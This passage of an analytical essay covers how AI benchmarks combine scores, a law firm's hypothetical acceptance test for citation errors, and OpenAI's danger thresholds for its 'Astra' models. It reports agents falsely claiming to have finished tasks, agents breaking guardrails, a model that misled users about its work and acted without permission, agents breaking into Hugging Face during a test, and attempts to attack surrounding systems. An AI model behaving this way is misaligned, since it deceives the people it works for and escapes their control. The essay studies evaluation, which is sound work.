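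One mistake can also make an answer fail several criteria. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a question about a clinical data file. The question asks, among other things, for the codes that record whether patients have been unable to leave home. One criterion requires all eight codes, and another requires the correct value for each. Astra found only three of the codes, so it failed both criteria.

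The same answer shows how partial credit can overstate a model's performance. Astra missed five of the eight codes and did not mention that one form had no field for arthritis, but it still met four of the seven criteria, or 57%. One of those four required it to list no wrong codes, which is easier for a model that lists few. Across GDP.xlsx, an empty reply would meet 263 of the 791 criteria, because many forbid a particular error or apply only if the reply mentions something. GDP.pdf also has criteria that forbid particular claims, so a model that meets 77% of the criteria has not necessarily found 77% of the facts it needed.

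### When most of the work is worth nothing

Scoring a task zero when one requirement fails makes sense if the person who asked for the work can use it only when all of it is right. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives an insurance example. A driver who lives full-time in a motor home causes a collision on a highway, and the question is whether two kinds of cover apply. Models identified the driver at fault and read the main insuring agreement correctly, but they stopped before the exclusions, which rule out vehicles used as homes, and wrongly answered that the injured person was covered.

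Maintainers, the people responsible for an open-source project, make a similar yes-or-no decision when they choose whether to merge a proposed change. FrontierCode 2.0, which the software company Cognition built with maintainers, is meant to measure whether a change is good enough to merge. In August 2025 and again in 2026, METR studied AI-written code that passed automated tests but that maintainers would not merge. Those changes had to pass the tests to be merged, but passing more tests would not have made up for their other faults.

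But a rejected change can still be useful. A maintainer may ask for corrections, and fixing a nearly finished change is often quicker than writing one from scratch. The value of partial work depends on how hard the missing part is to find. Shepard and Salimans found that agents often hid it by declaring success, as they did in 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A common mistake was to process part of a list and report the whole list as done. If an agent answers 10 of 12 emails but says it answered them all, someone has to check all 12 to find the two it missed.

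This is the best argument for strict scoring of such agents, though it would be weaker for an agent that reported what it had left undone. Both versions of AutomationBench check only the final state of the software, so an agent that honestly reports two unanswered emails scores no higher than one that falsely claims to have finished.

### What strict scores hide

Strict scoring gives no credit for progress short of complete success. Mistral Large 3 and Nova 2 Pro both passed 2% of GDP.pdf tasks, though Mistral met 51% of the criteria and Nova only 40%. On AutomationBench, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5%. When Shepard and Salimans added a hint sheet listing which software functions to call, Haiku scored around 80% to 100%. Finding the right functions was a bottleneck, and the strict score gave Haiku almost no credit for work it could mostly do once it had been told which ones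 to use.

Garre and colleagues answer this objection by using both measures. They rank models by tasks passed and use the share of criteria met for closer analysis. Among the 11 models for which Surge AI published both, the two measures rank models in nearly the same order, so strict scoring affects the size of the gaps between models more than their order. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 swap first and second place, and three models that tie at 2% of tasks passed differ in the share of criteria met.

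All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady improvement look sudden. With 12.75 independent criteria, raising the chance of meeting each from 70% to 71% adds about 0.2 points to the pass rate, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds nearly four. If a model improved by one point a month on each criterion, its pass rate would barely change for a long time and then rise quickly. The effect is milder on GDP.pdf because real criteria are not independent, but it is still visible. Mistral Large 3's share of criteria met is 11 points higher than Nova 2 Pro's, but their pass rates are the same. GPT-5.5's share is only eight points higher than Kimi K2.6's, but its pass rate is twice as high.

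The steep part of the curve can reflect a real change. If a customer can use only complete answers, the number of usable answers does jump. But a forecaster would have had more warning from results on the individual criteria than from the pass rate.

A strict score also depends on which criteria the rubric's author chose. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* shows an answer by Gemini 3.5 Flash to a question about Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of inherited connective tissue disorders. The question asks which subtypes are associated with mutations in a particular gene and what distinguishes them. The answer met ten of 11 criteria but failed the task because it listed a related condition as a separate subtype. It would also have failed if it had classified everything correctly but omitted easy bruising from the symptoms. A doctor might consider one of these errors much worse than the other.

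FrontierCode separates blocking checks from non-blocking ones, so its scores can depend heavily on how each criterion is classified. A code change that fails only one criterion, worth 5% of the rubric, scores 95% if that criterion is non-blocking and zero if it is blocking. Cognition worked with maintainers on the benchmark, which is better than guessing what they want, but maintainers of different projects may disagree about what should stop a merge.

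Grading errors matter more under a strict rule too. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that an answer has met, a perfect answer to a GDP.pdf task with the average number of criteria passes only 88% of the time. A mistake in the model's favour usually makes no difference, because the answer still has to meet every other criterion. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI use different AI judges and feed the documents to models differently. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 33.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2%, while Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard lists them at 34.2% and 30.7%. A post by Artificial Analysis (2026), published five days after it reported the 33.2%, put Astra at 31%. A two-point difference between models is therefore weak evidence that one reads documents better.

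Low scores on these benchmarks also reflect how their makers chose the tasks. Garre and colleagues kept a GDP.pdf question only if at least two leading models had made a serious error on it, and they warn that the pass rates do not describe professional document work in general. Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder by adding irrelevant records and misleading names. Haiku scored 97% on a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions.

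### Offsetting returns when task scores are averaged

AutomationBench gives no partial credit. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.9% on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6%, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus completed, and Opus failed 70% of those that Gemini completed. Some of this difference may be luck, since the scores come from a single run, but here too, the nearly equal totals don't show which tasks each model can handle.

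Averaging over repeated attempts also lets successes offset failures. Garre and colleagues say that companies automating document work need to know what a model gets right "every single time". Their score does not measure this because it averages five attempts, so a task that a model passes three times out of five scores 60%. AA-AnalystAgent, an Artificial Analysis test of data analysis, is stricter and credits a question only if all five attempts succeed. If attempts were independent, a model with an 80% chance of success on each one would score about 33%.

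Offsetting goes furthest in the Intelligence Index, where the 657 tasks of AutomationBench-AA share a weight of 5%. One guardrail violation lowers the index by at most

5 / 657 = 0.0076 points

A violation lowers the composite score less if the agent would have missed some objectives anyway. Solving one more FrontierCode task in all three attempts adds 0.11 points, which offsets almost 15 violations, even if the agent would otherwise have completed each of those workflows perfectly. The loss also doesn't depend on how serious the violation is. An unwanted email to a colleague and the deletion of a customer database would both give their task a zero.

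A benchmark's scoring rule also changes how much a given improvement raises the index. GPT-5.5 leads Kimi K2.6 by 13 points on GDP.pdf tasks passed and by eight on criteria met. Kimi leads Nova 2 Pro by ten points on tasks passed and by 29 on criteria met. At a weight of 5%, Kimi's lead over Nova adds 0.5 points to the index under strict scoring, which counts only tasks passed, and would add 1.45 if the index used criteria met. Strict scoring thus gives weak models little index credit for reading documents better, and gives strong models more for the same improvement.

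An agent that breaks a guardrail scores zero on the task, the same as an agent that does nothing, so it loses only the credit it would otherwise have earned on that task. Suppose a cautious agent meets 60% of the objectives and never breaks a guardrail, while a bold agent meets all the objectives but breaks a guardrail in 30% of its tasks. The bold agent averages 70% and the cautious one 60%, so a developer who wants the higher score has a reason to build the bold one. A company using the agent might well prefer the cautious one, because the bold one would leave damage to repair in three of every ten tasks.

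## A law firm's red line for citations that cannot be found

A company that uses an agent can write its own acceptance rule and test the agent on its own work, rather than accept the trade-offs built into a benchmark. Reynolds works through such a rule for a group of employment lawyers in Ontario who are considering an AI research assistant. The rule tolerates a few defects of most kinds, but it doesn't tolerate even one citation that can't be found. Reynolds invented all the results to show how the rule works, so they are not evidence about any real product.

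### The firm's test

When a lawyer sends the assistant a request, it searches the firm's legal database and drafts a one-page memo, which a lawyer then checks line by line. The firm wants to use the assistant for two kinds of question: whether a termination clause in an employment contract is enforceable, and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable.

The firm freezes the model, database index, search settings, instructions, citation checker and review procedure, since changing any of them could change the results. It then takes 200 requests of each kind from files it did not use in development. Before seeing any memo, two supervising lawyers list the controlling authorities (the sources of law that decide the question) for each request.

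The assistant drafts two memos for each request. For the second, the testers insert similar but legally irrelevant cases near the top of the search results. The correct answer stays the same, so the second memo tests whether the assistant relies on a case because it is relevant or because it ranks high. Different lawyers review the two memos, and blind scorers assess each one before and after review.

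A memo has a substantive defect if it contains a citation that leads nowhere, cites a passage that does not support the claim attached to it, or omits a controlling authority. The firm fixes three verdicts in advance:

- Supported: the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of defective final memos is below 3%, and no final memo contains an unfindable citation.
- Defeated: the lower 95% bound is above 3%, or a final memo contains an unfindable citation.
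- Unresolved: any other result.

The upper bound is the highest defect rate that is plausible given the result. If the true rate were higher, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. With 200 memos and no unfindable citations, the verdict is "supported" for zero or one defective memo, "unresolved" for two to ten, and "defeated" for 11 or more.

| Request and retrieval | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound | Unfindable citations in final memos | Verdict |
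|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, altered | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, altered | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |
| Later model or database index | none tested | none tested | none | none tested | Unresolved |

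The two termination-clause results differ by one defective memo. Under altered retrieval, 1% of final memos were defective, but the sample was too small to rule out a rate above 3%. If the firm had planned to test 208 memos instead of 200, two defects would have been few enough to pass. It can't add eight memos now, because extending a test after seeing a narrow miss gives the assistant a second chance to pass. Reynolds would let the firm collect new altered cases if the answer is worth the cost, but would not let it count the ordinary memos among them.

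The reasonable-notice results fail both requirements. Even the lower bounds are well above 3%, and the unfindable citations alone would have been enough to reject the claim.

Most of the difference between the two kinds of request arose during review. Under ordinary retrieval, the drafts had fairly similar defect rates, 19% for termination clauses and 26% for reasonable notice. Review cut the number of defective memos from 38 to 1 for termination clauses, but only from 52 to 18 for reasonable notice. If the firm had measured review only on termination clauses and assumed it worked equally well on reasonable notice, it would have expected one or two defective notice memos after review.

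After a supported verdict, the firm still has to compare reviewed drafting with other policies, such as using no assistant or using one only for search suggestions, and decide how many minutes of a lawyer's time each policy is worth.

### What a pooled result would hide

Reynolds insists on separate verdicts because, if the firm wants to approve both uses, success on termination clauses cannot make up for failure on reasonable notice. Even if he pooled his two samples equally, the defect rate under ordinary retrieval would be above the limit, at 4.75% (19 of the 400 final memos).

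A different mix would hide it. If termination clauses make up a share t of all requests, the pooled defect rate is

0.5% × t + 9% × (1 − t)

which is below 3% when t is more than about 71%. Suppose the firm tests 400 requests in the order they arrive, and nine in ten concern termination clauses. At the same defect rates, it would expect about two defective memos among the 360 on termination clauses and four among the 40 on notice. Six defects in 400 give an upper bound of 2.9%, so the assistant would pass. The firm would then use it for notice requests, where one memo in 11 is defective.

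The ban on unfindable citations might not prevent this. Two such citations in 200 notice memos make a rate of 1% if they were in different memos. At that rate, a sample of 40 memos would contain none about two thirds of the time.

A pooled defect rate weights each task by how often it is requested, even though nobody chose those weights. With nine termination requests for every notice request, a one-point drop in the termination defect rate offsets a nine-point rise in the notice defect rate. A manager who cared only about the total number of defective memos might accept that trade, but the firm can approve one use and refuse the other, and it needs separate defect rates to do so.

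### How often real tools get the law wrong

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) is the real counterpart to Reynolds's example. It tested commercial research tools whose makers had advertised them as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. These tools retrieve documents from a legal database and give them to a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers registered their 202 questions before running the test, so they could not pick questions that the tools had already failed.

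LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it refused to answer, or gave no sources, on more than 60% of the questions. A firm that limited only hallucinations would rate Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI about equal, although Ask Practical Law AI was far less useful. The firm therefore also needs a minimum for usefulness.

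Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited a real Supreme Court case, Robers v. United States, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Such an error would not cross Reynolds's red line, because anyone can find the case. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports the range of 17% to 33% as a rate of fabricated citations, but the range mostly reflects errors that a check for fabricated citations would miss.

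The tests took place in spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study does not cover Lexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. In April 2026 a US appeals court still found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), though one case does not show how often this happens.

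A newer study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), compared three legal AI products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 research questions in July 2025. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers, who worked without generative AI, scored 69%. Makers could withdraw their products before publication, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results.

Those scores are weighted sums, so strong marks elsewhere can offset bad citations, which is what the Ontario firm wants to forbid. Accuracy counts for 50%, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. An otherwise perfect answer with no usable source gets 60%. If it mixes correct and erroneous sources, it can get one of the three points available for sources, which brings it to 73%, above the lawyers' average. A firm could not tell from the totals how often a product invents a case.

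Court records suggest that invented cases remain common. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The number depends on how many people use AI and how carefully courts check for hallucinations, so it is not an error rate. The paper also cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations did not decline consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

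### What zero failures can show

The firm's ban is a choice of values, and even a perfect test record can't show that an assistant will always obey it. Suppose a final memo contains an unfindable citation with probability r, independently of the other memos. The chance of finding none in n memos is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

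For n = 200 this is 1.49%. An assistant that passed with a perfect record could still put an unfindable citation in one memo in 67. If the firm produced 2,000 memos a year, about 30 of them could contain one.

| Memos tested, none with an unfindable citation | Upper 95% bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.49% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of test memos, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many memos. A firm of ordinary size will never review the 30,000 memos needed to lower it to about 1 in 10,000.

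A single failure is also hard to interpret. One unfindable citation in 200 memos brings a verdict of "defeated", but the lower 95% bound on the true rate is only 0.026%, or one memo in about 3,900. The red line has no middle range like the one for other defects, where two to ten failures mean the assistant has not been shown to be either adequate or inadequate.

A zero-failure requirement is easier to pass on a small test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% has an 82% chance of completing 200 memos without a failure, but only a 14% chance of completing 2,000. A supplier that could choose the sample size would therefore choose a small one. The firm can prevent this by fixing the size in advance, as Reynolds does, or by stating the requirement as an upper bound on the failure rate, which becomes easier for a good assistant to meet as the sample grows.

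### Does a ban give one outcome infinite weight?

In a weighted sum, enough good research elsewhere can offset an unfindable citation unless such citations have infinite weight, and an infinite weight has absurd consequences. Suppose one assistant produces an unfindable citation in one memo in a million and saves two hours of work on every memo, while another produces one in every two million memos and saves no time. The firm would have to choose the second. It would also have to prefer writing no memos at all, since a lawyer working without an assistant can mistype a volume number. People usually accept even a small risk of death for a large enough benefit, as when they drive to work or agree to an anaesthetic.

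A defender of the red line can answer that a ban need not give unfindable citations infinite weight. The firm can set a limit on the probability of an unfindable citation, such as one memo in 1,000, and choose the most useful assistant within it. Both assistants in the example are within the limit, so the firm picks the one that saves two hours. The firm rejects any assistant above the limit, however useful, and ignores differences in risk below it.

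This answer removes the absurd choices, but the firm still has to pick the limit, and any limit implies an exchange rate between lawyers' time and unfindable citations. Suppose a quick review takes ten minutes and leaves an unfindable citation in 0.2% of memos, while a full review takes 30 minutes and leaves one in 0.05%. A limit of 0.1% requires the full review. The firm then spends 20 extra minutes on every memo to prevent 0.15 bad memos in 100, or about 222 hours of lawyers' time for each bad memo prevented. That may be reasonable, given that courts punish lawyers who file invented cases, but a partner who thinks it is too much time is arguing for a looser limit.

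A limit per memo can also leave a high risk over a whole year. If each memo has a 0.1% chance of containing a citation that cannot be found, a firm that produces 2,000 memos a year has an 86% chance of at least one such citation. To have a 95% chance of a year without any, the firm would need a rate of about one in 39,000 memos, which no affordable test could establish.

The firm can avoid much of this difficulty by applying the ban to individual memos as well as to the assistant. Before a memo is sent, someone opens every citation in it. If a citation can't be found, the firm holds the memo until a lawyer has fixed it. This takes a few minutes of work, so an absolute rule at this stage doesn't require anyone to give up large benefits to avoid a tiny risk. Reynolds's design already includes line-by-line review, but two unfindable citations got through it, so the firm should check whether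 reviewers actually open the links.

Relying on another AI system for that check would be risky. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI models to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, only about 41% of its alarms were correct. The models had the most trouble with subtle errors, so they may do better at the simpler job of checking that a case exists.

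### Whether the firm drew the line in the right place

Magesh and colleagues argue that a real case cited for something it does not say may be more dangerous than an invented one, because it is harder to spot. A reader who looks up an invented case finds out at once, but one who looks up Robers v. United States finds a genuine decision and has to read it to discover the mistake. Reynolds's rule is stricter about the error that is easier to catch, banning invented cases but allowing a small rate of miscited real ones.

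Some proposed professional rules cover more than citations that cannot be found. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A proposal in Texas would require anyone who signs a court filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

There are still reasons to limit the absolute ban to citations that cannot be found. Two people will almost always agree on whether a citation leads to a real document, but whether a passage supports a claim is often a matter of judgement. When Magesh and colleagues had a second person classify 48 answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, the two classifications matched in 85.4% of cases. If a single error can fail an assistant, that much disagreement would make the verdict depend on who scored it. An unfindable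 citation in a reviewed memo is also strong evidence that nobody looked it up, which casts doubt on the rest of the review.

The firm could treat misstated cases more strictly without banning them outright. Reynolds has the scorers report the three kinds of defect separately, so the firm could set a stricter limit on unsupported claims than on omitted authorities. That would add another hurdle, making a good assistant more likely to fail by chance.

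### The cost of several hurdles

The chances of passing each test multiply, as they do for the criteria of a benchmark task. An adequate system that passes each of four independent tests 95% of the time passes all four only 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). The drop is smaller when results on the tests are positively correlated.

An assistant must be very good to pass one of the firm's tests 95% of the time. The table gives the chance of at most one defective memo in 200, ignoring the separate ban on citations that cannot be found. The last column assumes that results are independent and that the firm requires success in all four combinations of request and retrieval. Reynolds's firm does not require success in all four.

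| True rate of defective final memos | Passes one test | Passes all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 93% |
| 0.18% | 95% | 81% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 29% |
| 1% | 40% | 3% |
| 3% | 2% | almost never |

If the assistant's true rate of citations that cannot be found is 1%, a third of the firm's limit, the test would still fail to support a finding that it meets the limit more than half the time. Nearly all of those results would be unresolved, so the firm could run a larger test, whereas a rule with only two verdicts would have rejected the assistant.

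Approving each use separately, as Reynolds's firm does, creates the opposite risk. An assistant with a true defect rate of exactly 3% on all four uses has about a 2% chance of passing any given test but a 6% chance of passing at least one of the four. Reynolds acknowledges that his rule gives no guarantee against this and recommends stricter bounds for a firm that wants that guarantee. Dividing the 5% allowance equally among the four tests would raise the upper bound for one defect in 200 from 2.35% to about 3.15%, and the only supported result in his table would become unresolved.

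Using the lowest score as the composite has a similar cost. Suppose a system's true score is 70 on each of ten tests, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard errors below zero, so the lowest score averages

70 − 1.54 × 3 = 65.4

The system has no weak area, but its lowest score makes it look nearly five points worse than it is. The average of its ten scores would be centred on 70, with a standard error of less than 1. If a buyer required 65 on every test, it would fail about 39% of the time.

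The rule that causes those false failures also catches real weaknesses that an average can hide. A system with a true score of 62 on one test and 80 on the other nine would easily pass if its average had to be at least 65, but would pass only about 16% of the time if it had to score at least 65 on every test.

### How licensing exams combine hurdles and averages

Bodies that license doctors and other professionals must also keep out people who lack an essential skill without failing too many competent ones by chance. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, describes the final step of credentialing as verifying every credential the job requires. This rule is conjunctive, so an excellent exam result cannot make up for a missing degree.

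Some offsetting is common within the exams. Onishi (2018) describes the clinical skills part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which then required candidates to pass three components separately: a clinical encounter, communication with patients, and spoken English. Within the clinical encounter, examiners combined scores, so a stronger result on one task could make up for a weaker one on another. This limited the hurdles to three and based each decision on several observations. The Ontario firm could likewise require success on each type of request while letting strong memos offset weak ones of the same type within the 3% tolerance.

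The firm's red line most closely resembles a must-pass item on an exam. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) reports that some test developers require both a sufficient total score and competence on one item or a small set of items. A candidate who doesn't show that competence fails the exam, whatever their total score. This is meant to protect the public in jobs such as testing drinking water. But one item is a small sample of a candidate's ability, so bad luck affects a must-pass result more than it affects the total score.

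One remedy is to collect more observations. Schauber and Homer, in *Challenging the norm*, say that a typical end-of-term exam at a medical school has around 100 items and that licensing exams might have two or three times as many. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. For the system with a true score of 70 on ten tests, doubling the length of each test would raise its chance of clearing a minimum of 65 on all of them from 61% to 91%, and tripling it would raise the chance to 98%. Longer tests would not make it easier for a system with a true score below the minimum to pass.

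Allowing retakes takes less work. If a competent candidate passes each of four tests 95% of the time and may retake each one once, the chance of passing all four rises from 81% to 99%. But retakes also help weak candidates, and they are a poor fit for a red line. An assistant that puts an unfindable citation in one memo in 200 has a 37% chance of completing the firm's 200 requests without one. If the supplier may try three times, with new requests each time, the chance of at least one attempt without an unfindable citation is 75%.

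## Developers' danger thresholds and release decisions

The Ontario firm asks whether an assistant is good enough to use. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also have to ask whether a model is too good at something dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They judge dangerous capabilities one category at a time, so a model's weak biology skills can't offset its strong hacking skills. Developers still make trade-offs when they weigh the evidence within a category, decide whether their safeguards are strong enough, or consider what competitors are doing.

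### Why the highest score decides

A developer might score models for danger from 0 to 100 in three categories. Suppose model P gets 85 for cyberattacks, 20 for biological weapons and 15 for speeding up AI research, while model Q gets 45 for each. Q has the higher average, 45 to 40. But P's low scores in the other two categories don't hinder someone who wants to use it to shut down a hospital's computers, because that requires only its skill at cyberattacks. A rule for protecting the public should therefore use each model's highest score, which is 85 for P and 45 for Q.

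The generalised mean approaches the maximum as its exponent p rises without limit, and the minimum as p falls without limit. If safety is defined as 100 minus danger, P's highest danger score becomes its lowest safety score, 15, so a conjunctive rule that requires a safety score of at least 50 in every category rejects P. The drawback is that the maximum ignores every score below the highest, so Q would get the same result if two of its three scores were zero.

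### OpenAI's categories and levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework. Its *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The thresholds below are from version 2 (April 2025), and OpenAI applied them to Astra.

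| Category | High: the model can | High requires | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help people with basic technical training create known threats | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
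| AI self-improvement | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Strong security | Fully automate AI research |

A model that reaches Critical in any category needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

Most thresholds with two conditions join them with "or", so the strongest result sets the level within a category too. But the safeguards are mostly specific to the category that triggered them. A model rated High in cybersecurity doesn't need extra protection against biological misuse, and a High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. The same rating therefore carries quite different obligations depending on the category.

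The rule for choosing categories is much less cautious than the rule for acting on them. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A danger that fails any one of these five criteria gets no threshold. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories on these grounds, saying that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. As a result, no persuasion result can now trigger the framework's safeguards by itself. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society has to respond but doesn't think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

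### From test results to a level

OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed that capability threshold or ask for more research. According to OpenAI, the decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". No published formula determines how many failed tests would offset a success.

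Averaging test results can understate what a model can do, because a success proves an ability while a failure may only mean that the testers used the model badly. A model that produces a working attack in one attempt out of 20 can produce one, even though its average score is 5%. OpenAI therefore tests versions that rarely refuse, gives them the best available tools, and treats the results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

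OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company concluded it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that the model meets the threshold and lists the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test with 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

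The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, but the expert-led tests that OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI made a cautious judgement in concluding that Astra could do the same elsewhere. A committee with the same discretion could decide the other way, for example by attributing a perfect score to leaked answers without investigating further.

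### How safeguards offset capability

Under the framework, OpenAI may release a model even at the Critical level if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Capability can therefore increase while the remaining risk stays the same, if the safeguards improve enough.

Suppose a harmful request that gets an answer does an average of H units of damage, and the safeguards stop a share b of such requests. The expected damage per request is

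H × (1 − b)

In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so 8.5% got through with Astra and 41% with Sol. If refusals were the only safeguard, an answered request would have to do 4.8 times as much damage with Astra as with Sol for the two models' expected damage to be equal.

That exchange rate is only an illustration, partly because it ignores repeated attempts. If ten attempts had independent chances of success, at least one would get through 59% of the time with Astra and 99.5% of the time with Sol, and the rate would shrink from 4.8 to 1.7. OpenAI also uses automated filters, monitoring and account bans, which can reduce the number of harmful requests that succeed. If a further layer stopped nine in ten of the requests that the model answered, only 0.85% would get through with Astra. This assumes that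 requests that get past one layer are no more likely than others to get past the next.

OpenAI also limited Astra's most powerful cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model itself went first to selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The company could therefore sell Astra's help with science or office work without arguing that those benefits outweighed the danger of cyberattacks. The Ontario firm does something similar when it approves an assistant for termination clauses but not for reasonable notice.

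The restrictions hinder people doing legitimate work, including those who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A stricter filter catches more attacks but interrupts more honest users, so whoever sets its sensitivity also decides how many interruptions to accept for each additional attack caught.

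Critics object that OpenAI has not said how much remaining risk is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, praises its clearer structure and its attention to models misbehaving inside the company. But it finds that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance and therefore commit OpenAI to little. Outsiders could compare test results with a limit such as "at most one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts", but not with "sufficiently minimize". No single number fits every kind of attack, as OpenAI would probably reply, but it could still publish a limit for each safeguard. Under the framework, staff are already supposed to set an "efficacy threshold" for each one they choose.

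The order to halt development was similarly open to interpretation. Version 2 did not specify a Critical standard for safeguards, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it described new safeguards in a series of posts. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it classified Astra as a Critical model. OpenAI can argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then, but nobody outside the company can check this without a published Critical standard.

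### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did not let GPT-6.1 Astra's gains make up for its failures. Four weeks after naming the model's predecessor, Astra, a Critical model, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the new model wrote better and handled complex jobs better on its own, but sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes carried on without permission, even when using outside services could be risky. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor.

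No danger category had to change level for this to happen. The tests concerned alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend, and the framework has no High or Critical level for alignment. But the framework counts evidence that a model follows instructions as one possible safeguard against harm caused by the model itself. Exceeding instructions more often weakens that safeguard, so the same level of cyber skill leaves more risk. The evidence on Astra, by contrast, had supported this safeguard. In tests that gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none, though zero attempts in, say, 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

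Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra 6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" but also that everything in safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Users want a model that keeps working when a task gets hard, and a model that asks permission at every step would rarely exceed its instructions but would be tiresome to use. The bar for GPT-6.1 was therefore a minimum, and better writing could not make up for falling below it. OpenAI presumably set that minimum by judging how much persistence it was willing to give up.

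OpenAI hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base for later versions. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian report, lists the model's levels as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also OpenAI's first public model at High in self-improvement. The release means that OpenAI judged the model acceptable, but readers would need both the alignment results and the standard they had to meet to check that judgement.

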